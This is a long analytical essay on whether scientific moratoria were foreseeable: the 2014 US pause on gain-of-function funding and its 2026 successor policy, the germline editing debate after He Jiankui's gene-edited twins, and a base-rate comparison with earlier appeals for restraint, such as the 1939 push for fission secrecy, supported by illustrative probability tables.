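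The group's statement opened with the accidents, but they did not cause the group to form. Osterholm, who signed the statement, said that the meeting had been planned for weeks and that several members had belonged to an informal network since 2012, according to *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens* in CIDRAP News, which his centre publishes. Members of this network therefore had some insider knowledge and could have foreseen a public call, though they did not control the government's response.

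The opposing group, Scientists for Science, published its own statement on July 28 with 36 signatories, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. They said that research on dangerous pathogens could be done safely and was essential for understanding disease. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* reports that they also argued a cost-benefit calculation would be unreliable, because the results of such research are often unexpected and build up over time. They rejected the comparison with 1975, saying that extensive regulations now covered their work.

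The dispute was largely about how to treat a small chance of an enormous disaster. In a rough calculation he later gave the advisory board, Lipsitch estimated a 0.2% chance that a year's work in one high-containment laboratory would infect somebody, and a 5% to 60% chance that an influenza-like infection would then spread. Multiplying these gives a pandemic risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year. If ten laboratories did such work for ten years, the total risk would be about 1% to 10%.

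Stephen Eubank, who builds models of epidemics, replied that natural influenza pandemics were far more frequent than this, so the extra risk might be worth taking if the research helped prepare for them. Lipsitch answered that nobody was proposing to do nothing, and that the research should be compared with other influenza research that could not start a pandemic. The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. Kawaoka said that his laboratory's work had produced a high-yield virus for making H5N1 vaccine. Peter Hale of the Foundation for Vaccine Research said that none of the vaccine manufacturers that answered his foundation's poll saw any advantage in gain-of-function studies for developing vaccines.

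Neither side was likely to persuade the other by October, but both had proposed some form of organised discussion, and Scientists for Science wanted a neutral party, such as a national academy, to host it. An outsider who read the two statements could have predicted with some confidence that there would be an official discussion of risks and benefits. It was much less clear whether the experiments would stop during that discussion.

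The lists of signatories were also a poor guide to who would support a halt. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, signed the Cambridge statement, which asked for experiments to be curtailed. When the government did this three months later, he called it "a knee-jerk reaction" and told the advisory board that he strongly opposed moratoriums. Ian Lipkin of Columbia University signed the Scientists for Science statement, but he wanted the government to review risky proposals before anyone spent money on them.

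### Misleading signs from the government

The advisory board was the obvious place for an official discussion, but it had not met since November 2012. Its charter required two meetings a year. On Sunday, July 13, the day before the Cambridge statement, 11 of the board's 23 members learned by email that the NIH was replacing them. The NIH called this routine rotation. Osterholm, one of the 11, told Reuters that the agency had also cancelled three telephone meetings about weighing the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, each at the last minute.

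By the summer of 2014, observers had reason to think that federal oversight of gain-of-function research was weakening. Pandora Report's *Is the NSABB Still Relevant to Today's Biosecurity Challenges?* (2014) said on July 16 that the board had been "effectively sidelined". In August the biologist Richard Ebright, who had also signed the Cambridge Working Group's statement, said there could be "no serious doubt" that the NIH intended to eliminate review of gain-of-function experiments. Two months later the government paused funding for them and asked the same board to lead the review.

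The board's chair, Samuel Stanley, gave a more mundane explanation, which now looks more accurate. He said the board had been waiting for a delayed federal policy on how universities should oversee research that people could misuse. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB chief says board's idling due to slow fed policy work*, he also said that the NIH's plan to reconvene the board in the autumn had nothing to do with the accidents. Someone who trusted Stanley would have expected an autumn meeting, but on a different and less dramatic subject.

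That federal policy finally appeared in September, but Akst notes in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that it left out gain-of-function research. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that officials had decided to leave the subject alone. In hindsight, it is at least as likely that they left it out because they were already preparing something separate.

Some signs did point toward a pause. Republican members of a House committee wrote to the NIH director on July 28 that the accidents had made the advisory board even more important, and asked why the NIH had dismissed the board's members. But their letter concerned oversight in general, and Congress often complains to agencies without changing what they fund.

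### What the White House stopped

The pause applied to projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route (U.S. Government, 2014). (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Scientists could still study natural strains unless their tests were likely to have the same effect.

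Officially, the halt was binding for new federal funding and voluntary for all other work. But Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, an analysis for Congress, writes that agencies also directed their contractors to stop such work. The NIH continued to accept applications, and its reviewers made a note if they spotted an experiment that the pause might cover. Officials could then ask the applicant to redirect the project.

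The pause directly affected few scientists. Shea reports that the main funding institute, which had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year, sent letters to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts. But the pause's narrow scope was hard to see from its wording. Casadevall pointed out that viruses mutate constantly, so it was difficult to say when a scientist should "reasonably" anticipate a more dangerous one.

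A project could be exempted only if it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Requests began almost at once, because the pause covered work that few people had been worried about. When the advisory board met on October 22, Kanta Subbarao of the NIH said the pause would halt her laboratory's work on a mouse for testing MERS treatments while an outbreak was under way. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, an influenza researcher, said it covered studies of how viruses escape vaccines. Even Lipsitch, who had welcomed the pause, thought including disease surveillance went too far. The board asked for a faster exemption process, and over the following months the NIH let some of the projects resume, including work on MERS.

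Baruch Fischhoff, whose experiments on hindsight bias had appeared almost 40 years earlier, also spoke at the meeting. He thought the document was ambiguous because it came from agencies that were each trying to solve a different problem. If he was right, an outsider would have struggled to predict the terms even after learning that a pause was coming. Anthrax and smallpox had dominated the summer's news, but the pause covered neither. The inclusion of MERS was slightly easier to guess, because Osterholm had mentioned in July that scientists were becoming interested in doing similar experiments with it.

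### The three checkpoints

In October 2013, a funding pause within about a year would have required at least two unlikely events. Suppose an observer saw a 20% chance of a major laboratory scandal and a 10% chance that the government would respond to one by halting gain-of-function funding. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of a pause, or perhaps 3% after allowing for other ways it could happen. Past policy also supported a low estimate. Shea describes federal funding moratoria as "relatively uncommon" and notes that since 2001 the government had responded to fears about the misuse of biology with guidance and case-by-case review.

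By mid-July 2014 the scandal had happened and the Cambridge statement was public. An official review had become likely, but the government could easily have conducted one while the research continued, as some of those lobbying it wanted. If an outsider had put the chance of a review at 65%, the chance of a halt during that review at 25%, and the chance that such a halt would begin by the end of October at 50%, they would have estimated about an 8% chance of a halt by then.

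Officials had better information. Hebbeler told the advisory board that the idea for the pause arose "in the midst of" the laboratory incidents and that an interagency group did most of the deliberating. All of the probabilities in the table are illustrative, and those for officials are especially rough because he did not say when the group decided.

| Checkpoint | Observer | Formal review of, or new federal limits on, gain-of-function research by the end of 2015 | Federal funding pause by the end of October 2014 |
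|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Outsider | 25% | 3% |
| October 2013 | Official | 30% | 3% |
| Mid-July 2014 | Outsider | 65% | 8% |
| Mid-July 2014 | Official in the agencies' group | 80% | 25% |
| Early October 2014 | Outsider | 65% | 3% |
| Early October 2014 | Official in the agencies' group | 98% | 85% |

As in 1974, a sensible outsider would have become less confident of a halt just before it came. The September policy had not mentioned gain-of-function research, and Ebola was taking up most of the attention officials and journalists gave to viruses. The advisory board was about to meet for the first time in two years, and most people would have expected the government to hear its advice before stopping anything. The White House announced the pause five days before the meeting.

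In October 2013, probably no one had inside knowledge of the coming pause. The officials who later designed it had no reason yet to consider one, so they could not have predicted it much better than a careful reader of the news. Berg, by contrast, had already given up one of his own experiments almost three years before his letter.

Fouchier came closest to anticipating a government halt when he admitted in January 2012 that the influenza researchers feared one. He was right that the government would act and that it would halt research, but he gave no date. The pause came 33 months later, after his group's own moratorium had ended. The Cambridge group called for a halt but did not predict one. Ebright made the boldest claim of the summer about the government's intentions, but he got the direction wrong.

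Within five days of the pause, Lipsitch told the advisory board that the scientific community now had a moratorium because an earlier debate about such research had faded in 2004. That may well be part of the cause, but the debate had been dormant for most of a decade without producing a moratorium, so nobody could have used this fact to predict one in 2014.

### Was it self-restraint?

The 2014 pause doesn't meet the definition of a self-restraint norm, because virologists did not share an expectation that they should hold back. Dozens of them had just signed a statement to the contrary. Many of the scientists who wanted a halt were epidemiologists or public health experts who would lose little from it. In 1974 and 2012, by contrast, some of those who asked for restraint would have to stop their own experiments.

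Kawaoka complied with the pause although he thought it was wrong. He said he would do so once he understood which of his projects it covered, and his laboratory voluntarily suspended work on the high-yield vaccine virus. But he also wrote to a reporter, in an email that KBIA (2014) quotes, that after the rules introduced since 2012, "I do not know what else is needed." A survey of influenza researchers' opinions would have been a poor way to predict either the pause or their behaviour during it.

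Still, scientists played a large part in bringing about the pause. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* describes it as an apparent response to renewed lobbying by critics of the work. Without the Cambridge group and its informal predecessor, officials might have treated the accidents purely as a problem of laboratory safety. The pause is best understood as the result of one side of a divided profession persuading the government when the other side's assurances about safety were unusually hard to believe.

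Government involvement made the form and timing of the pause harder to foresee. In a field of a few dozen laboratories, an outsider can read what the leading scientists publish and ask them what they think. But the officials who designed the pause published nothing about it beforehand, and a handful of them could act without anyone else's agreement. Government involvement also made compliance much easier to foresee, because researchers cannot spend grants they have not received. It was uncertain whether researchers would follow the voluntary request, and whether the work would move to countries with fewer restrictions, a possibility Shea raised.

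### From a pause to a ban

The government aimed to finish its review and adopt a new policy in less than a year. At the advisory board's first meeting, one member said this sounded like a massive undertaking. The NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, after 38 months, when the health department adopted a new framework for reviewing proposals to create or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The influenza researchers' moratorium had lasted about six times as long as planned, and the funding pause lasted more than three times as long as planned. Two cases provide only a weak base rate, but the announced length was a bad forecast in both, and sceptics said so at the time.

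A broader oversight policy followed in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research, and the NIH soon began to stop work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to the University of Maine's summary for its researchers, the NIH would terminate such projects run by foreign organisations in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest until a new policy took effect.

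The White House missed its deadline for that policy. Reason (2025) reported in September that critics of gain-of-function research now feared the administration would fail to impose meaningful restrictions. They were too pessimistic, as Ebright had been in 2014. The White House approved a policy on July 20, 2026, and released it eight days later.

The new policy goes much further than the 2014 pause. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright and applies to any biological agent or toxin, not just three kinds of virus. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, lists seven outcomes that can bring an experiment under the ban if the experiment could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Research that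 might lead to any of the seven must go to a new independent review board.

Supporters and critics disagree about the policy's scope, as they did in 2014. Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter oversight for more than a decade, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The report also says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The administration also wants to manage the risks of privately funded research, but it needs Congress to pass a law to do so.

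NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 90 days (until late October 2026) to set up the review board and 120 days (until late November) to publish detailed guidance. The suspended projects cannot proceed until both are in place.

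## Were the calls for a germline editing moratorium after He Jiankui foreseeable, and was their outcome?

When He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in November 2018, leading scientists had already spent more than three years telling one another not to make such children. An outsider could therefore have expected an outcry whenever somebody did it, and probably a new call for a moratorium. The birth was much harder to foresee from outside, though about 60 people knew or suspected what was coming. It was easiest to predict that no global moratorium would follow, because many of the people best placed to organise one already preferred a different approach.

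### A ban or a list of conditions

The debate became urgent after 2012, when Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues turned CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, into a versatile tool for editing genes. By early 2015 there were rumours that someone had used it on human embryos, and two groups published appeals about a week apart.

*Nature* published the stricter appeal on March 12. In it, Edward Lanphier and four co-authors asked scientists not to modify human embryos even for research, according to Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*. Lanphier chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group for cell and gene therapy. The five feared that a public outcry would hold up gene therapies for living patients, whose children would not inherit the changes.

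The second appeal, in *Science*, came from a group that met in Napa, California. Doudna led the group, which included David Baltimore and Paul Berg, two organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference. They supported transparent research but "strongly discouraged" any attempt at clinical use, according to *Moral reasons to edit the human genome*.

Readers disagreed about whether this amounted to a moratorium. Wade (2015) reported in the *New York Times* that the biologists had called for a worldwide one, and *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats* likewise describes a "self-imposed temporary moratorium". But Brokowski (2018), in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, coded the same appeal as not clearly asking for a moratorium.

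The rumours proved true in April, when Junjiu Huang of Sun Yat-sen University published the first report of CRISPR editing in human embryos. He had used embryos that could not develop into babies.

That December the American, Chinese and British science academies held a summit in Washington, which Baltimore chaired. The organisers concluded that it would be "irresponsible" to make edited children unless and until scientists knew more about the risks and benefits and there was "broad societal consensus". In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies opposed clinical use for the time being but said that trials "might be permitted" later under ten conditions. These included a serious disease, no reasonable alternative, credible safety data, long-term follow-up and transparency. The committee admitted that its criteria were "necessarily vague", and it did not ask for an international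 ban.

A cautious reader could treat these texts as a ban, because nobody came close to meeting the conditions and broad societal consensus might never arrive. But the texts did not name anyone to decide when a scientist had met the conditions, which made it easier for an ambitious reader to treat them as a checklist. In 2017 the German Ethics Council, cited by Brokowski, observed that opinion seemed to have shifted from forbidding germline editing while its risks were unknown to allowing it once scientists had measured them properly.

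Brokowski's review, published in April 2018, is the best record of the norm shortly before the twins were born. It covers 61 statements issued since 2015 by scientific societies, ethics councils, companies and others. The groups considered germline editing impermissible at the time in 54% of the statements, and in another 11% they said the same but were open to allowing it under certain conditions. Their position was unclear in 30%, and in the remaining 5% they were open to exploring germline editing.

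Only nine of the 61 statements clearly asked for a moratorium, seven in 2015 and two in 2016. None of the 25 statements from 2017 and early 2018 did, and two expressly rejected the idea. A forecaster in March 2018 would have seen wide agreement that nobody should make an edited baby yet, but declining interest in the word "moratorium".

### Sixty people and a secret

In *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, the journalist Jon Cohen (2019) reconstructed who knew about the experiment and when. In January 2017 He Jiankui spoke at a small meeting in California that Doudna had organised with William Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Stanford. He Jiankui discussed edits in mice, monkeys and discarded embryos, and ended by warning that it would be "extremely irresponsible" to create gene-edited people before solving the safety problems. Five weeks later, he asked a hospital in Shenzhen for ethical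 approval to do so.

He Jiankui planned to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. The prospective fathers had HIV, but a standard way of washing sperm already prevented them from passing it to their children. The edit was supposed to protect the children from infection later in life. On June 10, 2017, the first two couples agreed to take part.

The following month, He Jiankui told a CRISPR conference at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that germline editing was "going to happen in the near future" and that one failure could kill the field. The audience did not learn that the trial had begun. Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for He Jiankui, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected the truth before it became public.

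Their reactions varied widely:

- Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician who had helped write the academies' 2017 report, heard in January 2018 that an ethics panel had approved the study. Porteus spent at least half an hour explaining why it was wrong and assumed that this had worked.
- Stephen Quake, He Jiankui's former supervisor at Stanford, had advised against the experiment. On hearing in April that a woman was pregnant, Quake wrote, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"
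- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's company, responded to the same news by objecting that the edit met no real medical need and put the child's health at risk. Mello also asked not to be "kept in the loop".
- Bill Efcavitch, another adviser, secretly hoped the experiment would fail.

Michael Deem, He Jiankui's doctoral adviser, sat in on the trial's first consent meeting. In *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, Williams notes a 2022 report that Deem regularly received data from the trial, which Deem denies.

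None of these people raised the alarm in public. *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that some defended their silence by saying they were unsure what He Jiankui intended. Hurlbut told Cohen that people had been unsure what to do. Uncertainty is a plausible explanation for Porteus and Hurlbut, who did not realise in January 2018 that the trial was well under way. It is less convincing for those who knew about the pregnancy in April, seven months before the news broke.

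In 1974 the insiders had been planning restraint, but in 2018 they knew that somebody was about to violate it, which would have helped them to predict the trigger and the reaction. Efcavitch recalls thinking that He Jiankui was much more likely to be "demonized" than "lionized", but this recollection came after the forecast had proved right. Mello's email is better evidence because it was written at the time, and critics made much the same objections in November. Quake's email suggests that the reaction was not quite certain.

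### Did anyone predict the first birth?

Several people came close to predicting He Jiankui's experiment in print. Wade reported in March 2015 that biologists feared some physicians would push ahead before anyone could assess the technique's safety. That December, *Human Germline CRISPR-Cas Modification* predicted that germline editing trials "may soon be pursued". This was correct if "soon" means within three years, since the first trial started in 2017 and the twins were born in October 2018, but wrong if it means within a year. Neither warning included a date or a probability, so neither can be given a Brier score.

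At least one doctor had also already gone abroad to avoid restrictions. In 2016 *New Scientist* revealed that the New York fertility doctor John Zhang had created a baby with DNA from three people, using a procedure in Mexico that US rules did not allow. In May 2018 Zhang argued in the *Washington Post* that editing babies' genes would one day be as safe and common as mobile phones. Three months later Zhang and He Jiankui privately discussed opening a clinic together in China.

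A reader who put these signals together could have predicted that someone would eventually try, without knowing who. Suppose 1,000 fertility clinics could have made an edited baby, and each had a 0.1% chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one would try that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The real number of capable and willing clinics was surely much smaller in 2018, but the calculation shows how someone can still break a norm that nearly everybody accepts.

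Experts were nevertheless startled. The news shocked Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who specialises in the biosciences, as he recalls in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (2019). Doudna had heard the January 2017 talk but had "no inkling" that the speaker planned to use CRISPR clinically. When she received an email with "Babies born" in the subject line, days before the news became public, she at first took it for a joke.

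Two weeks after the announcement, MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018) described Huang's 2015 work as a step on an "inexorable path to designer babies", and in 2019 Doudna suggested that germline editing had become inevitable in 2015. Both judgements may be right about the long run, but the people making them already knew about the twins, and neither judgement would have helped anyone predict whether the first edited babies would be born in 2018 or 2028.

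### The call of March 2019

He Jiankui had planned to reveal the births in a journal article after a second international summit, due to begin in Hong Kong on November 27. The plan failed when a reporter at *MIT Technology Review* found a description of the trial in an official Chinese registry. More than 100 Chinese scientists called the research "crazy" in a signed declaration. The summit's organisers also condemned the experiment but declined to call for a ban.

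On March 13, 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries made that call in *Nature*. They included Charpentier, Berg, the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang, and Eric Lander, who led the Broad Institute in Massachusetts. Cohen, in *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*, and WHYY's *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies* (2019) set out the terms:

- Governments would voluntarily pledge not to allow any clinical use of germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years.
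- After that, a country could allow a specific use if it gave public notice, took part in an open international assessment and had broad support at home. The notice period might last two years.
- Research on embryos that nobody intended to implant could continue, and so could gene therapy for living patients.

These terms required little of the signatories because, unlike Berg's 1974 letter, the call did not stop any laboratory research. That made the 2019 call more likely than a call for real sacrifice would have been, but it also made the signatures weaker evidence of commitment.

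The NIH backed the call at once. Its director, Francis Collins, who generally opposed moratoriums, said this one "should be put into effect immediately", according to Axios' *NIH and experts call for global moratorium on editing human embryos* (2019).

Doudna, who had led the 2015 appeal in *Science*, did not sign the 2019 call for a moratorium. Scientific American reports that by then she thought the time for one had passed, and that scientists needed international requirements with consequences for breaking them. She also told NPR that she disliked the word "moratorium" because it might drive people into hiding. Both concerns are reasonable, though strict penalties could also drive people into hiding.

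Baltimore's objection was harsher. After the Hong Kong summit he had called a ban "draconian" and "antithetical to the goals of science". In March he agreed that germline editing was not yet safe or medically justifiable, but he saw no need for a moratorium and complained that those calling for one were turning the issue into "one of semantics". Yet in 1974 Baltimore had signed the letter asking scientists to defer two types of recombinant DNA experiment. Berg, Baltimore and Doudna had signed together in 2015, but a prediction of their 2019 positions based on that would have been right about only one of them.

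The dispute was partly about wording, but the two sides also disagreed on substance. Lander agreed with critics that something close to a moratorium already existed, and urged them to "embrace the M-word". Under the call, every government would first say no, and a country that later wanted to say yes would have to justify this to the rest of the world. Opponents wanted to define safe and justified use without a formal halt. George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, asked who would decide when to lift a moratorium and whether it would encourage lawmakers to impose even tighter restrictions.

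### Why the academies and the WHO chose standards

The presidents of the US National Academies of Sciences and Medicine and Britain's Royal Society replied on the same day in the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019). They shared the authors' concerns but did not endorse a moratorium. They pointed out that the organisers of both summits had already called clinical use irresponsible. The presidents were setting up an international commission to define the criteria any proposed trial would have to meet.

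This choice followed from the academies' earlier work. In 2017 their committee produced ten vague conditions, so the obvious next task was to make them precise. The academies also had no power to bind governments, but they normally write technical standards. They may have been reluctant to imply that their previous statements had been too weak, but they did not say so.

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee in December 2018. On March 19, 2019, the committee asked for an international registry of human gene-editing studies. The Transmitter reports that journals would refuse to publish unregistered work and funders would require registration. Such a registry is practical, because a registry entry exposed He Jiankui, but that entry came to light only after the twins were born.

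The main disagreement about the earlier texts is whether a clearer ban would have stopped the experiment. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, argues that the 2017 report helped give rise to He Jiankui by failing to draw a clear enough line. Alta Charo, who co-chaired the committee behind the report, doubts that a moratorium would have changed anything.

The best evidence for Hurlbut's view comes from a dinner in Hong Kong on November 26, 2018, where Charo asked He Jiankui about the principles in the 2017 report and a similar British one. He Jiankui replied, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria." But the experiment plainly failed at least two of the ten conditions, since there were other ways to avoid HIV and the trial was far from transparent. A scientist who could read those conditions as permission might have found a way around a moratorium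 too, so Charo's view seems more likely to be right about He Jiankui. A formal moratorium might still have changed the behaviour of his confidants, who would have found it harder to tell themselves that the rules were unclear.

### Did the call fail?

No global moratorium followed. The first open challenge came within three months. In June 2019 the Russian molecular biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to implant edited embryos, according to Discover's *NIH Director on Human Gene Editing*. Rebrikov first targeted CCR5, as He Jiankui had, and later switched to a gene linked to hereditary hearing loss.

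But most of the field, including those who opposed a moratorium, still rejected clinical use. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, argued that a global ban already existed in effect because so many countries forbade the practice. WHYY counts about 30 countries with prohibitions, so many others had none. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that China changed its law and He Jiankui served three years in prison. As of November 2026, no country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

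The call failed by its authors' standard, because governments did not make the pledge. It accurately restated what most scientists already believed, but it deserves little credit for the restraint that continued, since the norm, the national laws and the technical problems were all older than the call. Rebrikov's change of target is weak evidence either way, because it may have had more to do with finding a better medical reason than with respect for a moratorium.

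### Judging the checkpoints

In March 2018, an outsider had to consider that a new call for a moratorium might come with or without news of an edited birth. Suppose there was a 3% chance that the public would learn of such a birth by the end of the year, and a 60% chance that leading scientists would then call for a worldwide halt by the end of March 2019. The 60% is reasonable because rumours about embryos in a dish were enough to prompt two appeals in 2015. If there was a 5% chance of a call without such news, the total chance was 0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.05, or about 7%.

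A confidant could have used the same formula with a much higher probability of a birth. If that probability is 25%, the total is about 19%. These figures, like those in the table, are only illustrations.

| Checkpoint | Observer | Public news of an edited birth by the end of 2018 | Prominent call for a worldwide halt by the end of March 2019 | Global moratorium by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
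| March 2018 | Outsider | 3% | 7% | 1% |
| March 2018 | Confidant of He Jiankui | 25% | 19% | 1% |
| Mid-November 2018 | Outsider | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Mid-November 2018 | Confidant who knew of the pregnancy | 60% | 50% | 2% |
| December 2018 | Outsider | Already public | 60% | 3% |
| Early March 2019 | Outsider | Already public | 25% | 3% |
| Early March 2019 | Author of the call or of a reply | Already public | 98% | 4% |

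The confidant's 60% estimate in mid-November reflects He Jiankui's indecision about when to make the announcement. One text message mentions an announcement around November 20, while Ferrell planned to wait until a month or two after the summit.

By December He's experiment was public, and the main question was whether somebody would organise a letter calling for a moratorium. The Hong Kong organisers' refusal to call for a ban was evidence against this, but it also gave dissatisfied scientists a reason to write their own call. The WHO committee's meeting on March 18 and 19 was another clue, since anyone hoping to influence its members would want to publish before then.

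Besides the authors, Collins and the academy presidents must have seen the call before it was published, because their replies appeared in the same issue of *Nature*. Some of the people with advance knowledge therefore did not support the call.

An outsider who had read the academies' 2017 report and the news from Hong Kong could have judged a global moratorium very unlikely with about as much justification as Lander or Collins. A global moratorium needed many governments to act together, and the academies had spent three years developing conditions for the eventual use of germline editing.

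### New calls and new companies

If governments had adopted the suggested five-year halt in March 2019, it would have ended in 2024. In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. The Alliance's chairman had led the *Nature* appeal in 2015. ISCT (2025) cites the lack of evidence that heritable editing is safe, the small number of cases where it would help, and the absence of ethical agreement. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the statement has no legal force.

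The organisations announced their call two months after a conference in Washington, without a new scandal like the one in 2018, so a forecaster who waited for a startling experiment would not have predicted it. Soon afterwards, in August 2025, NPR (2025) reported on Manhattan Project, the first company to announce publicly that it would try to edit human embryos to create babies. Its co-founder, Cathy Tie, promised to work "in the light". In November the three organisations reaffirmed their position in response to such efforts.

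Undark (2026) names three companies with ambitions of this kind: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive, and Tie's company, by then called Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026) that Tie sees state "Right to Try" laws as a way around federal prohibitions. Stein (2026) writes in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin now aims to show that the potential benefits outweigh the risks.

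Preventive has raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI, and has looked at working outside the United States, according to Business Standard (2025). Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company will not bring a baby to term until preclinical research shows that the technology is safe. KQED relays a claim that executives privately said they had found an interested couple. Harrington calls the claim inaccurate.

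The science has also improved. In June 2026 a team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported correcting harmful variants in human embryos with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Center for Genetics and Society (2026) describes the method as relatively efficient, though the researchers cautioned about clinical use. Zimmer (2026) reports that the team still needs to avoid embryos in which only some cells carry the edit, and that Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos, will support the next stage. Checking every cell would destroy the embryo, as Wits University explains, so researchers can test only a sample, which cannot prove that the edit worked in every cell. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can already use embryo screening instead.

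Scientists may oppose germline editing more strongly in public than in private. The Center for Genetics and Society reposted a journalist's account of scientists who secretly favour a more relaxed attitude to embryo editing but are mostly too timid to say so. Kuran calls this preference falsification. If it is widespread, support for the norm against germline editing could weaken quickly once a few respected researchers speak up. However, the evidence so far is a handful of private remarks, and no survey has established how common such views are.

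Governments are still deciding what rules they want. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 after critics asked for wider consultation, and a national meeting in October 2026 ended without a decision on whether to permit such editing. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued in a medical journal the same month for standards with credible international oversight. Preventive has promised to wait until the technology is safe, but without such oversight the company itself would judge when that is, much as He Jiankui was left to judge under the 2017 conditions.

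## How often do scientists hold back, and which early signs separate success from failure?

In nine disputes since 1939, prominent appeals to hold back research succeeded roughly half the time, but the estimate ranges from 27% to 73% depending on reasonable judgments about the doubtful cases. Appeals succeeded more often when a single body could already stop the work and when little money was at stake. Nine cases are too few to show that either sign would help predict future outcomes.

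### Why famous cases mislead

People remember 1974, 2014 and 2019 because somebody held back research or loudly demanded restraint. A list of such cases leaves out all the times when scientists were worried and nothing happened.

One of these was nearly overlooked. In 1992 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that mirror organisms, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in known life, "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life" (Ireland 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Despite the warning, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that wanted to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work. If 38 scientists had not called for a halt in December 2024, hardly anyone would now count the 1992 warning as a case.

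Nobody knows how many lines of research have seriously worried scientists since 1939, but suppose the number is 100. If nine of these led to a prominent appeal, and five of the nine appeals led to a halt, the success rate is 56% per appeal but only 5% per worry. A forecaster who has just read a prominent appeal needs the rate per appeal, while an outsider in July 1973, a year before any appeal about recombinant DNA, needed something closer to the rate per worry.

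Cases where scientists quietly held back are missing too. Paul Berg gave up his tumour virus experiment more than two years before the 1974 moratorium, and few people outside the field would know about it if he had not later asked other scientists to stop. Others may have dropped a dangerous idea without telling anyone. Forgotten worries probably far outnumber forgotten acts of restraint, but there is no good way to count either.

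### A rule for choosing cases

A dispute belongs in the comparison if it meets four conditions:

- Identifiable people asked researchers, or those with power over their work, to hold back a defined kind of work or its publication.
- They feared harm to people other than the researchers themselves.
- Somebody wanted to do the work and either could do it or expected to be able to.
- At least 18 months have passed since the request.

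Each dispute counts once, however many letters it produced, so the influenza researchers' moratorium of 2012 and the funding pause of 2014 share an entry. The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems also meets the conditions, but it is better left out because including it would make it partly circular to judge forecasts about AI by the base rate.

The rule lets readers challenge the choice of cases, but the set is incomplete. A thorough search would find others, such as research on embryos that mix human and animal cells, which the NIH stopped funding in 2015. The six comparison cases are simply well documented and varied.

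### Five older cases

Physicists' first attempt to keep fission results secret failed, though a later one succeeded. After German chemists reported in January 1939 that they had split uranium, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, feared that Nazi Germany might build a bomb. In February he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish anything about the neutrons that fission might release. Szilard and Enrico Fermi briefly delayed their own papers. Joliot-Curie's group published in *Nature* in March and April anyway, and the physicists in the United States then published too.

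By the summer of 1940, Europe was at war, German troops had occupied Paris, and American physicists had set up a committee to screen papers before publication. This time the system worked, and papers on plutonium that chemists wrote in 1941 did not appear until 1946. *Time* traces scientists' self-policing back to the request of 1939 but does not mention that colleagues turned it down. The physicists also withheld only their results, and many of them went on to build the bomb, so the case is a weak precedent for giving up research.

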